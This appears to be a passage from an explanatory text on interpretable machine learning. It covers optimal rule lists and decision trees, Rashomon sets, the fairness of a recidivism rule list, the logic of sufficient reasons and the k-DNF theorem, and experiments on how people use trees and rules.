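The last bound mattered most for the Florida data. Without it, the search ran for more than two hours and used about 250 gigabytes of memory before Angelino and colleagues had to stop it. With all the bounds, CORELS examined 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop.

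CORELS typically found the best list within a second or so and spent the remaining time proving that no other was better. This proof, called a certificate of optimality, is complete when the algorithm has evaluated or excluded every possible list. It covers only lists built from that pool of conditions, with that λ, on those training records. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new defendants, and a different kind of model or a condition missing from the pool might do better. But it does establish that no better list exists within those limits, which a greedy method such as CART does not. When a certified list fits its training data poorly, more searching won't help, and the problem must lie in the features, the form of the model or the data.

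### From lists to trees

A rule list is a lopsided tree in which one branch of every question leads straight to a prediction. Each question can combine several conditions, which saves space. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that lists whose rules have at most *k* conditions can express every tree with at most *k* tests on a path, as well as other functions. The Florida list has at most two conditions per rule. Written as a tree with one feature per test, it needs five tests, six leaves and a path of four tests.

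Searching for the best tree is harder than searching for the best list, because every test in a tree has two branches to fill in. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees of depth 4 on only 20 yes/no features. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

Programs such as GOSDT and STreeD use dynamic programming to make the search for the best tree manageable. They minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Once the top test is fixed, each person goes to only one side, so the program can find the best subtree for each side separately and add up their errors and penalties. It also stores the best subtree for each group of people, so it can reuse the answer when a different order of tests produces the same group. For example, men under 21 are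 the same group whether the tree tests sex or age first.

These methods can be fast. Rudin and colleagues report finding a seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds for 10,000 credit records with more than 1,900 yes/no features. They also describe shortcuts, such as guessing the tree's depth in advance or allowing only the splits that a boosted model has used. A wrong guess can exclude the best tree, so a certificate obtained this way depends on the guesses.

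Depth remains a serious limit. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, compared methods at depths 2 to 4 and found that at greater depths, methods using the full set of features hit time or memory limits. They instead search with a small set of candidate features at a time. With ten yes/no features and two outcomes, there are at most 2,048 different records, however many people the data cover, so the program can merge duplicates and give each merged record a weight. Merging doesn't change which tree is best, and it made STreeD up to 121 times faster on their five data sets. The program then keeps the features used by the best tree so far, replaces others and searches again. Each round can prove that a tree is the best for that round's candidates, but not for all the features. A tree of depth 4 can already have 16 leaves, so anyone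 who wants a readable tree is unlikely to need one much deeper.

### Rudin's case against the accuracy trade-off

Rudin argues that a readable model can be as accurate as a complicated one, contrary to what many researchers assume. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age, income or number of past strokes. She reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Her team's best predictors were sparse models produced after several rounds of correcting these problems.

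In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, who co-invented CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was grading CART rather than trees in general, since a good small tree may exist even if a greedy method can't find it. Breiman could hardly have checked this when CART appeared in 1984. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the 36-second Florida search would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from that year. On the Florida data, though, CART was about as accurate as CORELS, so the exhaustive search added a guarantee of optimality but no clear gain in accuracy.

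Rudin also offers a theoretical argument, which starts from another of Breiman's observations. Many data sets allow a large number of different models with almost the same accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best. For trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines it as every tree *T* with

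$$C(T) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, C(T^*)$$

where *C* is the objective, *T*\* is the best tree and ε is a tolerance, such as 0.03.

Suppose a complicated model predicts well, and so does every model whose predictions are close to its own. Simple models can often approximate complicated ones, as a few steps can approximate a smooth curve, and a simple model that comes close enough to this one will also predict well. A larger Rashomon set has room for more such groups of similar models, so it is more likely to include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists.

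*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes the large size of the set to noise, meaning that people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. The share of models that are about as good as the best one, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger in the simpler class.

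The weak point is that the ratio compares models with the best model in the simpler class, which may itself be much worse than a complicated model outside it. A high ratio is therefore evidence against a trade-off only if simple models can approximate the complicated ones well. Rudin states this as a condition of her argument, and it has to be checked for each problem.

### Listing all the good trees

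In the Florida data, similarly accurate models from a Rashomon set can make different predictions for the same person. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found the same list in all ten tests. The list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, but the predictions for Daniel and Maria both change.

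| Rule list | Daniel (20, no prior offences) | Maria (24, three prior offences) |
|---|---|---|
| Three rules, from seven of the ten tests | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Four rules, from the other three tests | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| Age and prior offences only | No rearrest | Rearrest |

A reader can see from each list exactly how it reaches its decision, but not why a court should use that list rather than one of the others.

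One response is to list all the good models and let people choose among them. Heile and colleagues point out that a program with the whole set can search it for, say, the fairest tree or one that avoids a certain feature. Finding the whole set is difficult. They cite an estimate that even a large Rashomon set, allowing five extra percentage points of error, contains about 10<sup>−37</sup> percent of the candidate models. The exact methods, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, extend the search for a single best tree to all trees within the error tolerance, and SORTeD lists them in order from the best. The time and memory they need grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of features.

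PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, is approximate but much faster. It uses a quick tree-building method to estimate what each split will cost, in errors and leaf penalties. Suppose the best tree costs 100 and the tolerance is 3%, so that a tree may cost up to 103. If the quick method finds subtrees costing 60 and 45 for the two sides of a split, the total is 105 and PRAXIS skips that split. If they cost 60 and 41, it keeps the split and looks for every left subtree costing up to 62, which is what remains after paying 41 for the right. It then does the same for the right side, and it raises either limit if it finds a cheaper subtree on the other side. PRAXIS can miss good trees when the quick estimate is too high, but in the experiments it regularly recovered almost all of them. With its default settings, its running time is at most proportional to

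$$|R|\, n\, k^3 d^3$$

for |*R*| trees, *n* records, *k* features and depth *d*, so the work for each tree it lists no longer grows exponentially.

All these methods require someone to turn numbers such as age into yes/no features first. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduces the first exact method that works with the ordered values directly. Its experiments show that coarse cut-offs can hide many good trees and even important features. The five age bands in the Florida study may have had the same effect. If so, the table above understates how many different answers Daniel and Maria could get.

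### Where small trees lose

Even in the favourable examples, the interpretable model sometimes does worse on some measure. On the credit data, the seven-leaf tree was 72% accurate and the best black-box model 73%. That is a difference of 100 people in 10,000, which a bank might reasonably care about. Angelino and colleagues also tried to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost detected the largest share of the weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS detected a middling share, with relatively few false alarms. Which is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

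AdaBoost was also the only boosting method in the Florida comparison. The comparison predates tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many tables in advance and then applied to new ones, so its finding of no significant difference can't be assumed to hold for them. Their possible gain is limited, however, because the bound on identical cases applies to every kind of model. When defendants with the same 13 features have different outcomes, no model can predict all of those outcomes correctly from those features. To do better, a model would have to find patterns that the short list misses or use more detailed columns.

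With little noise, the gap can be very large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the contrasting case of labels that follow exactly from a complicated function. The XOR chain on ten variables is an extreme example. If all combinations of values are equally common, a tree that tests at most nine of the variables on any path is wrong half the time at every leaf, while the circuit of nine gates is always right. All these trees have the same error rate, so their Rashomon ratio is 100%, even though a perfect model exists outside the class.

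Images and text are the most important cases. Rudin regards them as nearly free of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that neural networks dominate there. Their raw inputs also make poor primitives. "Is this pixel brighter than 0.5?" is a clear test, but the answer can change if the camera moves slightly, and it is almost no evidence of whether there is a chair. Angelino and colleagues say CORELS isn't designed for raw images, but suggest that other classifiers could first detect the parts of an image and CORELS could then combine the results.

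### A faithful list can still be wrong or unfair

The Florida list shows exactly how its predictions are computed, but they are wrong for about a third of people. Angelino and colleagues also found that, among people who were not rearrested, both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. The list doesn't include race, and when they made race available as a feature, none of the optimal lists used it. They suggest that the difference arises because black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records on average, with 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

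They say that a transparent model makes its fairness much easier to debate, but they don't claim that their list is fair. A defence lawyer can see that the list classifies a 20-year-old man with no record as a likely reoffender, and can object to that rule. A judge can see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, and many judges may not know that.

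Some problems cannot be seen by reading the rules, however carefully. CORELS learned to predict new charges rather than new crimes, so someone who reoffends without being caught is counted as a success, and an innocent person who is charged is counted as a failure. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, two people who behave identically can end up with different labels, and that difference in policing may also partly explain a longer record of past offences. CORELS can certify that a list is optimal for such data, but this does not correct the labels. The input names can also be unclear. Angelino and colleagues call the column of prior offences both "past crimes" and "prior convictions", and a reader would have to check the court files to find out which is right.

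## Which Boolean functions allow a short explanation of every decision

A defendant or a loan applicant usually wants the reason for one decision, not an account of the whole model. The Florida rule list gave Daniel a short reason, his age and sex. Some functions never allow a reason that short, even if their parts are simple. Researchers who apply logic to explanation have worked out which functions do, and these include more than shallow trees.

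### Why a path is not always a reason

Suppose a classifier κ gives an input *v* the decision κ(*v*). A set *A* of features is sufficient for that decision if every input *x* with the same values on *A* gets the same decision:

$$\text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in A, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would become insufficient if any one feature were left out. One decision can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths. For an applicant with a good income, no missed payments and a guarantor, the guarantor alone is one sufficient reason, and the income and payment record together are another.

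A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change would reverse the decision. It explains why the other decision was not made, whereas a sufficient reason explains why this one was. This applicant has two contrastive explanations. One consists of guarantor and income, and the other of guarantor and payment record. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, because the decision cannot change while all the features in a sufficient reason stay the same.

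The tests on a path through a decision tree are always sufficient for its decision, but some may be unnecessary, even though people often treat the whole path as the reason. For example, the lender's tree tests three features before refusing an applicant with a good income, a missed payment and no guarantor. The missed payment and the lack of a guarantor are her sufficient reason, since the tree would also have refused her with a low income. A notice copied from the path would list her good income as one of the reasons for the refusal. Three of the tree's five paths contain an unnecessary test.

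The number of unnecessary tests on a path has no upper limit. For the function $x_1 \lor \dots \lor x_n$, a tree can test the variables in order until it finds one that is true. If only $x_n$ is true, the path has *n* tests, although $x_n$ alone decides the outcome. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because whichever variable comes last may be the only true one. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that even trees of the smallest possible size can have arbitrarily redundant paths.

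One of their examples is a published tree for tic-tac-toe, learned by a program that searches for optimal sparse trees. It predicts whether X has won from five squares: the centre and the four corners. If X holds only the top-right and bottom-right corners among these, the path runs through all five tests, but the two corners X holds are a sufficient reason for the prediction. The whole tree is equivalent to this formula:

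$$\text{centre} \lor \big((\text{top left} \lor \text{bottom right}) \land (\text{bottom left} \lor \text{top right})\big)$$

A "yes" never needs more than two squares and a "no" never needs more than three, which is easy to see in this form but much harder to see in the tree itself. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss the same example in *No silver bullet* (2023) and doubt that most people could find the two-square reason by inspection.

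### How often real trees have unnecessary tests

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used a program to measure what share of the tests on each path could be removed in trees learned from public data sets. In many data sets, some cases had no redundant tests. But in the worst data set for IAI, a program that searches for optimal trees, about 60% of the tests on a path were redundant on average, and another tree learner, ITI, did worse. The IAI trees were at most eight tests deep. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they found by hand that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were redundant.

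Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for tests that could be removed from a path without changing any decision, because other paths with the same outcome already cover the extra cases the path would then match. They compared classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard library that grows trees greedily, with trees from IAI, which searches for an optimal tree. They found redundant tests in 175 of 196 scikit-learn trees (the analysis of another 21 ran out of time) and in 135 of 177 IAI trees. In the affected trees, an average of 33% of the scikit-learn tests and 10% of the IAI tests were redundant. Searching for an optimal tree therefore seems to reduce redundancy but not eliminate it.

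A computer can easily shorten a path. Izza and colleagues describe one procedure that goes through the features on the path one at a time. It frees a feature by following both branches wherever the tree tests it, and checks whether this opens a route to a leaf with a different decision. If it does, the feature goes back into the reason. Otherwise, it stays free. For an approved applicant with a good income, a missed payment and a guarantor, freeing the income leads only to "approve" leaves, and so does freeing both the income and the payment record. Freeing the guarantor too would open a route to a refusal, so the guarantor is the reason. The running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. In the experiments of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, each check took a small fraction of a second.

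The procedure can also find reasons that use no feature tested on the path. When an applicant has a good income and no missed payment, the lender's tree approves her without testing for a guarantor. If she has one, "because she has a guarantor" is still a sufficient reason, but it is only behaviourally faithful, since it doesn't match any test on the path. Izza and colleagues therefore restrict their explanations to features on the path. They also keep the tree's own conditions, so the reason is "income of at least $40,000" rather than "income of $52,300".

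They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A redundant path is still a correct explanation, and anyone with the tree can use a program to shorten the path. Their results are a better argument against sending applicants the raw path than against using trees.

### Rule lists and overlapping rules

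In a rule list, the rule that applies may not be enough on its own to guarantee the decision. When the lender's second rule refuses someone for a missed payment, the reason also has to include the lack of a guarantor, which keeps the first rule from applying. In general, a reader has to add at least one feature to block each earlier rule with a different outcome. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used this method on lists from CN2, a rule learner. The explanations were correct, but in the worst data set, about half of each explanation was unnecessary on average.

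Rule sets have no order, so two rules with opposite outcomes may apply to the same person, which Siala and colleagues call negative overlap. Suppose one rule approves anyone with a guarantor and another refuses anyone with a missed payment. If an applicant has both, the rule set needs another way to decide, such as a vote or a priority among the rules. Meeting a rule's conditions therefore no longer guarantees its outcome.

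They prove that if a rule doesn't overlap with any rule for a different outcome, its features are sufficient whenever it applies. If the set has no negative overlap at all and the rule has no redundant literals, its features are also a sufficient reason, so a person can copy it straight from the page. (Their proof is for conditions that fix a feature to a single value, which includes all Boolean literals.) A literal can be redundant for two reasons:

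- **The rest of the rule implies it.** If nobody without a job can have a salary above $50,000, a rule that requires such a salary doesn't also need to require a job.
- **Other rules cover the difference.** Written as rules, the lender's tree approves applicants with *H* ∧ ¬*M*, with *H* ∧ *M* ∧ *G*, or with ¬*H* ∧ *G*. Dropping *M* from the middle rule would add only applicants whom the *H* ∧ ¬*M* rule already approves.

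Siala and colleagues checked these conditions with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. In rule sets from Orange, a popular data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with opposite outcomes overlapped. In those from Boomer, 99% did. Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to improve accuracy, so no single rule explains a decision.

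They also tested Anchors, which explains individual decisions of any model with if-then rules that are supposed to be enough to guarantee the decision. They applied it to four kinds of model on data about income, lending and reoffending. In every case, some rules contradicted each other, and between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with opposite outcomes could both apply to the same person.

### The k-DNF theorem

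In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) ask which Boolean functions have, for a given number *k*, a sufficient reason of at most *k* features for every input. They find that a function has this property exactly when both the function and its complement (the function with every answer reversed) can be written as *k*-DNFs.

If a function and its complement both have a *k*-DNF, every decision has a reason of at most *k* features. When an input gets a "yes", some term of the function's DNF is true, and the features in that term are sufficient for the decision. When it gets a "no", the same holds for the complement's DNF. Conversely, if every decision has a reason of at most *k* features, joining the reasons for all "yes" inputs with OR gives a *k*-DNF for the function, and joining the reasons for all "no" inputs gives one for its complement.

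The lender's function passes with *k* = 2. Approval is $(H \land \lnot M) \lor G$, and refusal is

$$(\lnot H \land \lnot G) \lor (M \land \lnot G)$$

Both formulas have to be short. For the function $x_1 \lor \dots \lor x_n$, one true variable is enough to explain any "yes", but the only explanation for a "no" is that all *n* variables are false.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a function with this property needs at most $k^k$ terms, however many features the data contain. The complement has a similar formula, so at most $2k^k$ distinct explanations cover all possible decisions. For $k = 3$, that is at most 27 terms and 54 explanations.

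The proof relies on the fact that no input can get both answers. Every "yes" term must therefore contradict every "no" term: one includes some literal and the other includes its negation. For *k* = 3, the argument runs as follows:

1. List all the sufficient reasons for "yes" with at most three literals, and call their number *N*.
2. Pick any "no" term. It has at most three literals, and every "yes" term contains the negation of at least one of them. So at least *N*/3 of the "yes" terms share a literal.
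3. Assume that shared literal is true, and pick a "no" term that is still possible. The terms in the group must contradict it as well, so at least a third of them share a second literal. That leaves at least *N*/9 terms.
4. Repeat the step once more. At least *N*/27 terms now share three literals.
5. No term has more than three literals, so only one term can contain all three. Hence *N*/27 ≤ 1, and *N* is at most 27.

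If every "no" term is ruled out at some stage, the shared literals already guarantee a "yes". Only one sufficient reason can then contain them all, because any longer one would include an unnecessary literal. The count therefore stops even earlier.

The bound is exact, as the following example shows. Suppose a loan file is complete if it contains at least one of three proofs of identity, one of three proofs of address and one of three proofs of income. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sufficient reasons for calling a file complete, and a DNF needs a term for each. There are only three sufficient reasons for calling a file incomplete, one for each kind of proof that could be entirely missing.

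The theorem also shows how restrictive short reasons are. With *k* = 2, Cooper and colleagues report that every such function has one of three forms, all of which use at most four literals:

- $(a \land b) \lor (c \land d)$
- $(a \land b) \lor (b \land c) \lor (c \land d)$
- $(a \land b) \lor (b \land c) \lor (c \land d) \lor (d \land a)$

A model that can explain every decision with two features therefore depends on at most four features in total. Allowing longer explanations gives the model more freedom, but the limit on the number of explanations grows quickly, reaching 6,250 at *k* = 5. An applicant could still read her own five-feature explanation, but an auditor couldn't keep the full set in mind.

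### Parity and majority

A chain of XOR gates computes parity, which is true when an odd number of the *n* inputs are true. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every sufficient reason contains all *n* features, however short the chain is.

Parity's contrastive explanations, however, need only one feature, since changing any single feature reverses the decision. Short contrastive explanations therefore don't guarantee short sufficient reasons, but Cooper and colleagues show that the converse holds. If every decision has a sufficient reason of at most *k* features, a refused applicant can copy the values in the reason for somebody else's approval. Those values are sufficient for approval, so changing at most *k* features reverses her refusal.

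The majority function, by contrast, has short reasons but needs a deep tree. Suppose five loan officers vote on each application and the majority decides. Any three matching votes are a sufficient reason for the decision, so no reason needs more than three votes. But any decision tree for this function has a path that tests all five votes, because the first four can split two to two, leaving the fifth to decide. In general, every decision by a majority of 2*k* − 1 features has a sufficient reason of *k* features, but any tree for the function has a depth of at least 2*k* − 1.

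A tree of depth *k* guarantees reasons of at most *k* features, because the feature values along each path are sufficient to determine the decision. But a function with reasons that short may need a much deeper tree. The function $(a \land b) \lor (c \land d)$ has reasons of two features but needs a tree of depth 4. Decisions on the loan file with nine possible documents have reasons of three documents but need a tree of depth 9.

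The depth never has to exceed $k^2$, however, because the tree can test the variables in at most *k* rounds of at most *k* variables each. Each round tests all the untested variables of one "yes" term that is still possible. Every "no" term that is still possible contradicts this "yes" term on some untested variable, so the round tests at least one new variable from each of them. After *k* rounds, any "no" term that is still possible has no untested variables left, and the answers settle the decision. A tree of depth 25 may therefore compute a function whose every decision can be explained with five features.

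### Nested k-DNFs

Most *k*-DNFs have complements that are not *k*-DNFs, so a learning algorithm can't choose just any short terms that fit the data. Cooper and colleagues propose the nested *k*-DNF, which guarantees short reasons for both answers. Its terms come from a grid of literals with *k* rows and *k* columns. Each term takes literals from one or more rows, starting from the left of each row, and has at most *k* literals in total. With the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), for example, the possible terms are *a*, *c*, *a* ∧ *b*, *a* ∧ *c* and *c* ∧ *d*. The term *b* ∧ *d* is not allowed, because it skips *a* and *c*.

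This restriction keeps the reasons for "no" short. Such a reason must make at least one literal in every term false. If it makes two literals in the same row false, the one further right is unnecessary, because any term that contains it also contains the one further left. A minimal reason therefore makes at most one literal in each row false, or at most *k* in total.

Nested *k*-DNFs can express every function of *k* variables, and some functions that would need trees of depth $k^2$. But they can't express majority when *k* is 3 or more, and they can use at most $k^2$ different literals, whereas a tree of depth *k* can test up to $2^k - 1$ features. Cooper and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions there are more nested *k*-DNFs than trees of depth *k*. These conditions can be met only when *k* is at least 7, and at *k* = 7 they require between 49 and 282 features. A reason with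 seven features is rather long, so this result has little bearing on the sizes people would want to read.

To compare the two in practice, they wrote a simple heuristic for learning nested *k*-DNFs and tested it against CART trees of depth *k* on 11 public data sets. They learned one formula for "yes" and a separate one for "no". The selection below includes good and bad results for the new method.

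| Data set and *k* | Tree accuracy | Accuracy of formula for "yes" | Accuracy of formula for "no" | Leaves in tree | Terms in formula for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 3 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Car evaluation, 3 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Diabetes, 4 | 77.4% | 79.6% | 77.5% | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| Banknotes, 6 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 27.2 | 2.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 6 | 92.3% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 33.8 | 15.0 |

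Cooper and colleagues call the overall results comparable. That is fair for small *k*, but at *k* = 6 the trees are much more accurate on the banknote and tic-tac-toe datasets. The gap may come from the heuristic, since the accuracy of its formulas varied between runs. Nobody has yet compared optimal nested formulas with optimal trees.

The number of terms was usually less than half the number of leaves, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because a tree's leaves cover both outcomes and a formula's terms cover only one. A formula for "yes" has no term that explains a "no", so someone who receives a "no" has to find a set of false literals that rules out every term. That set is short, but finding it takes some work.

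### AtLeast and other richer primitives

Majority needs many terms in DNF because AND and OR can't count. For nine voters, the formula has 126 terms of five literals each. An operator called AtLeast, which is true when at least a given number of its inputs are true, replaces all of them:

$$\text{AtLeast}_5(x_1, \dots, x_9)$$

AND and OR are special cases, since AND requires all of the inputs to be true and OR requires at least one. A familiar example of this kind of model is a medical checklist that requires, say, at least three of a list of symptoms for a diagnosis.

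AtLeast shortens the model but not the reasons for its decisions. Suppose a bank reviews any payment that shows at least 3 of 20 warning signs. In DNF, this rule has 1,140 terms. A reason for reviewing a payment consists of three present signs. A reason for not reviewing one consists of 18 absent signs, because if only 17 were known to be absent, the other three might all be present. By the standard of Cooper and colleagues, this function needs *k* = 18, although the rule is easy to understand.

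AtLeast is also harder to read than AND and OR. The reader has to count across the whole list and can't tell what one sign does without knowing about the others. For example, a foreign address changes the decision only if exactly two other signs are present. This is manageable for one AtLeast over familiar inputs. But if the output of one AtLeast feeds another, the reader has to keep several counts in mind, and the short formula may be harder to follow than a longer one made of ANDs and ORs.

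### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

A short reason is of little use if nobody can find it. Cooper and colleagues treat the length of reasons and the difficulty of finding them as separate issues, and parity shows why. Its reasons always include every feature, so they are as long as possible but trivial to find.

To check whether a set of features is sufficient for a tree's decision, a program can follow every branch consistent with those features and look for a leaf with the opposite decision. The same method works for decision diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice. A decision diagram is like a tree except that its branches can merge, which can save a lot of space. For example, a diagram for the parity of ten variables needs only 19 tests, because all that matters after each test is whether the number of true variables so far is odd or even.

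Rule lists are harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change to the features would alter a list's prediction is NP-complete. The proof starts with several clauses, each an OR of three literals, and builds a list from them. Each clause gets a rule that predicts 0 if all three of its literals are false, and a final rule predicts 1 otherwise. The list therefore predicts 1 only for an input that makes every clause true, and deciding whether such an input exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A neural network can imitate such a list with a few units for each rule, so the question is at least as hard for networks.

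In the following table, "hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

| Question | Tree or decision diagram | Rule list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| What is one sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Would any change of features alter the decision? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

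Starting with a path and removing features until every remaining one is needed gives a reason, but not necessarily the shortest, because a different order of removal might have led to a shorter one. Izza and colleagues note that finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for a tree.

These results concern the worst case. In practice, SAT solvers found the redundant parts of explanations for the CN2 lists in a small fraction of a second per case. A suitable program can therefore extract reliable reasons from an ordinary rule list. But it is unrealistic to expect a person to do the same by reading the list, which is how many people imagine using an interpretable model.

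### What the strict definition leaves out

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, such as an unemployed person with a salary above $50,000. It may therefore include features that are needed only to cover impossible cases. Siala and colleagues rule out such cases by adding background knowledge, which can make reasons shorter, but somebody has to know the relevant facts and write them down correctly.

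The definition also rules out any reason that has an exception, however rare. With 99 voters, a sufficient reason for a "yes" majority needs 50 "yes" votes. But if the other voters are equally likely to vote either way, 20 "yes" votes already make a "yes" majority about 99% likely. Some researchers study probabilistic explanations, which are shorter but allow a small chance of error. These would suit someone who wants to understand a typical decision, but not someone who needs a guarantee.

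The length of a reason depends on the features used to express it. "None of the 20 warning signs was present" is a short sentence, but it counts as 20 features. Similarly, "most of the officers voted yes" is easier to understand than a list of particular officers. People often explain things with intermediate concepts like these, but the definition of Cooper and colleagues counts only the original inputs.

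In the loan-file example, three intermediate concepts would be enough: identity proven, address proven and income proven. The 27 reasons for calling a file complete then become one: all three are proven. Anyone who asks why the bank considers the identity proven can get a second explanation, such as "there is a passport". Each explanation is short, and readers can stop once their question is answered. However, the explanation is now true only if the concepts' names are accurate, and a name can be wrong, as the label on the lender's careless guarantor check was.

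## Experiments on whether people can use trees and rules

Naming a concept such as "identity proven" makes the loan-file explanation shorter, but people may not find it easier to use. Experiments on such questions measure whether people can predict the model's output (simulatability in practice), whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they trust it appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A change that improves one of these outcomes can make another worse.

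### Predicting the output

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and showed them rules about invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Half saw rules for recommending meals, and half saw rules of the same form for prescribing medicines. A meal rule might say that an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy in rainy weather, should get dairy or vegetables. Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, check whether a given recommendation did, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check.

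Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so they could vary a few properties at a time. They analysed the answers of the 367 people who passed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated change in how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (from 2 to 10 lines) | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output (2 or 5 items) | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
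| One more new concept (1, 3 or 5 concepts) | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each input (2 to 5 times) | +1.9 seconds (not significant) | +0.9 seconds (not significant) |

New concepts cost the most time. Going from one to five added about 24 seconds, whereas going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. (The effects of length were significant in only one of the two settings. The paper's text names the meals, but the p-values in its table point to the medicines.)

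People were faster when a long clause was written out each time than when it was replaced by a name and defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, because they make the rules shorter. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The experiment also put names at a disadvantage, because every question required readers to work through every concept and the concepts were new to them, whereas a bank clerk who already knows what "identity proven" means can skip its definition.

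None of these properties had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect both speed and accuracy. In the experiment on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to choose a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high for medicines and even lower for meals. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision is asking this harder kind of question.

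In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared trees with linear models. They asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Some participants learned from a tree of depth 2 or 3, some from the weights of a linear model, and some from both. The explanation was on the screen in some trials, and participants had to remember it in others.

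With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted the network's output 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. The trees were surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so following them perfectly would have given a score of 90%. With the tree on the screen, people fell 11 to 15 percentage points short of that, even though they had at most three tests to follow.

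Linear weights were easier to remember than trees, and accuracy did not drop significantly when the weights were hidden. On the wine data, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with trees. On the mushroom data, people with the explanation in view did better with trees (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom attributes having less linear effects. In an earlier study, they had asked 24 students to think aloud. Students using a tree from memory had to recall each test and threshold in turn, and one used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72. Those using weights could manage by remembering which attributes were important and the direction of their effects.

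Participants also had to change one attribute to flip the network's prediction. For wine, they succeeded in 26.8% of trials with trees and 43.6% with weights. Some of these failures occurred even though participants read the tree correctly, because a change that crosses a threshold in the surrogate tree may not change the network's prediction.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. According to Lage and colleagues, participants in this experiment preferred tables for a credit-scoring task and were more accurate with them. Larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based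 Models* (2018) that the relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output spot its errors more easily. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the versions gave the same predictions for all but one, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

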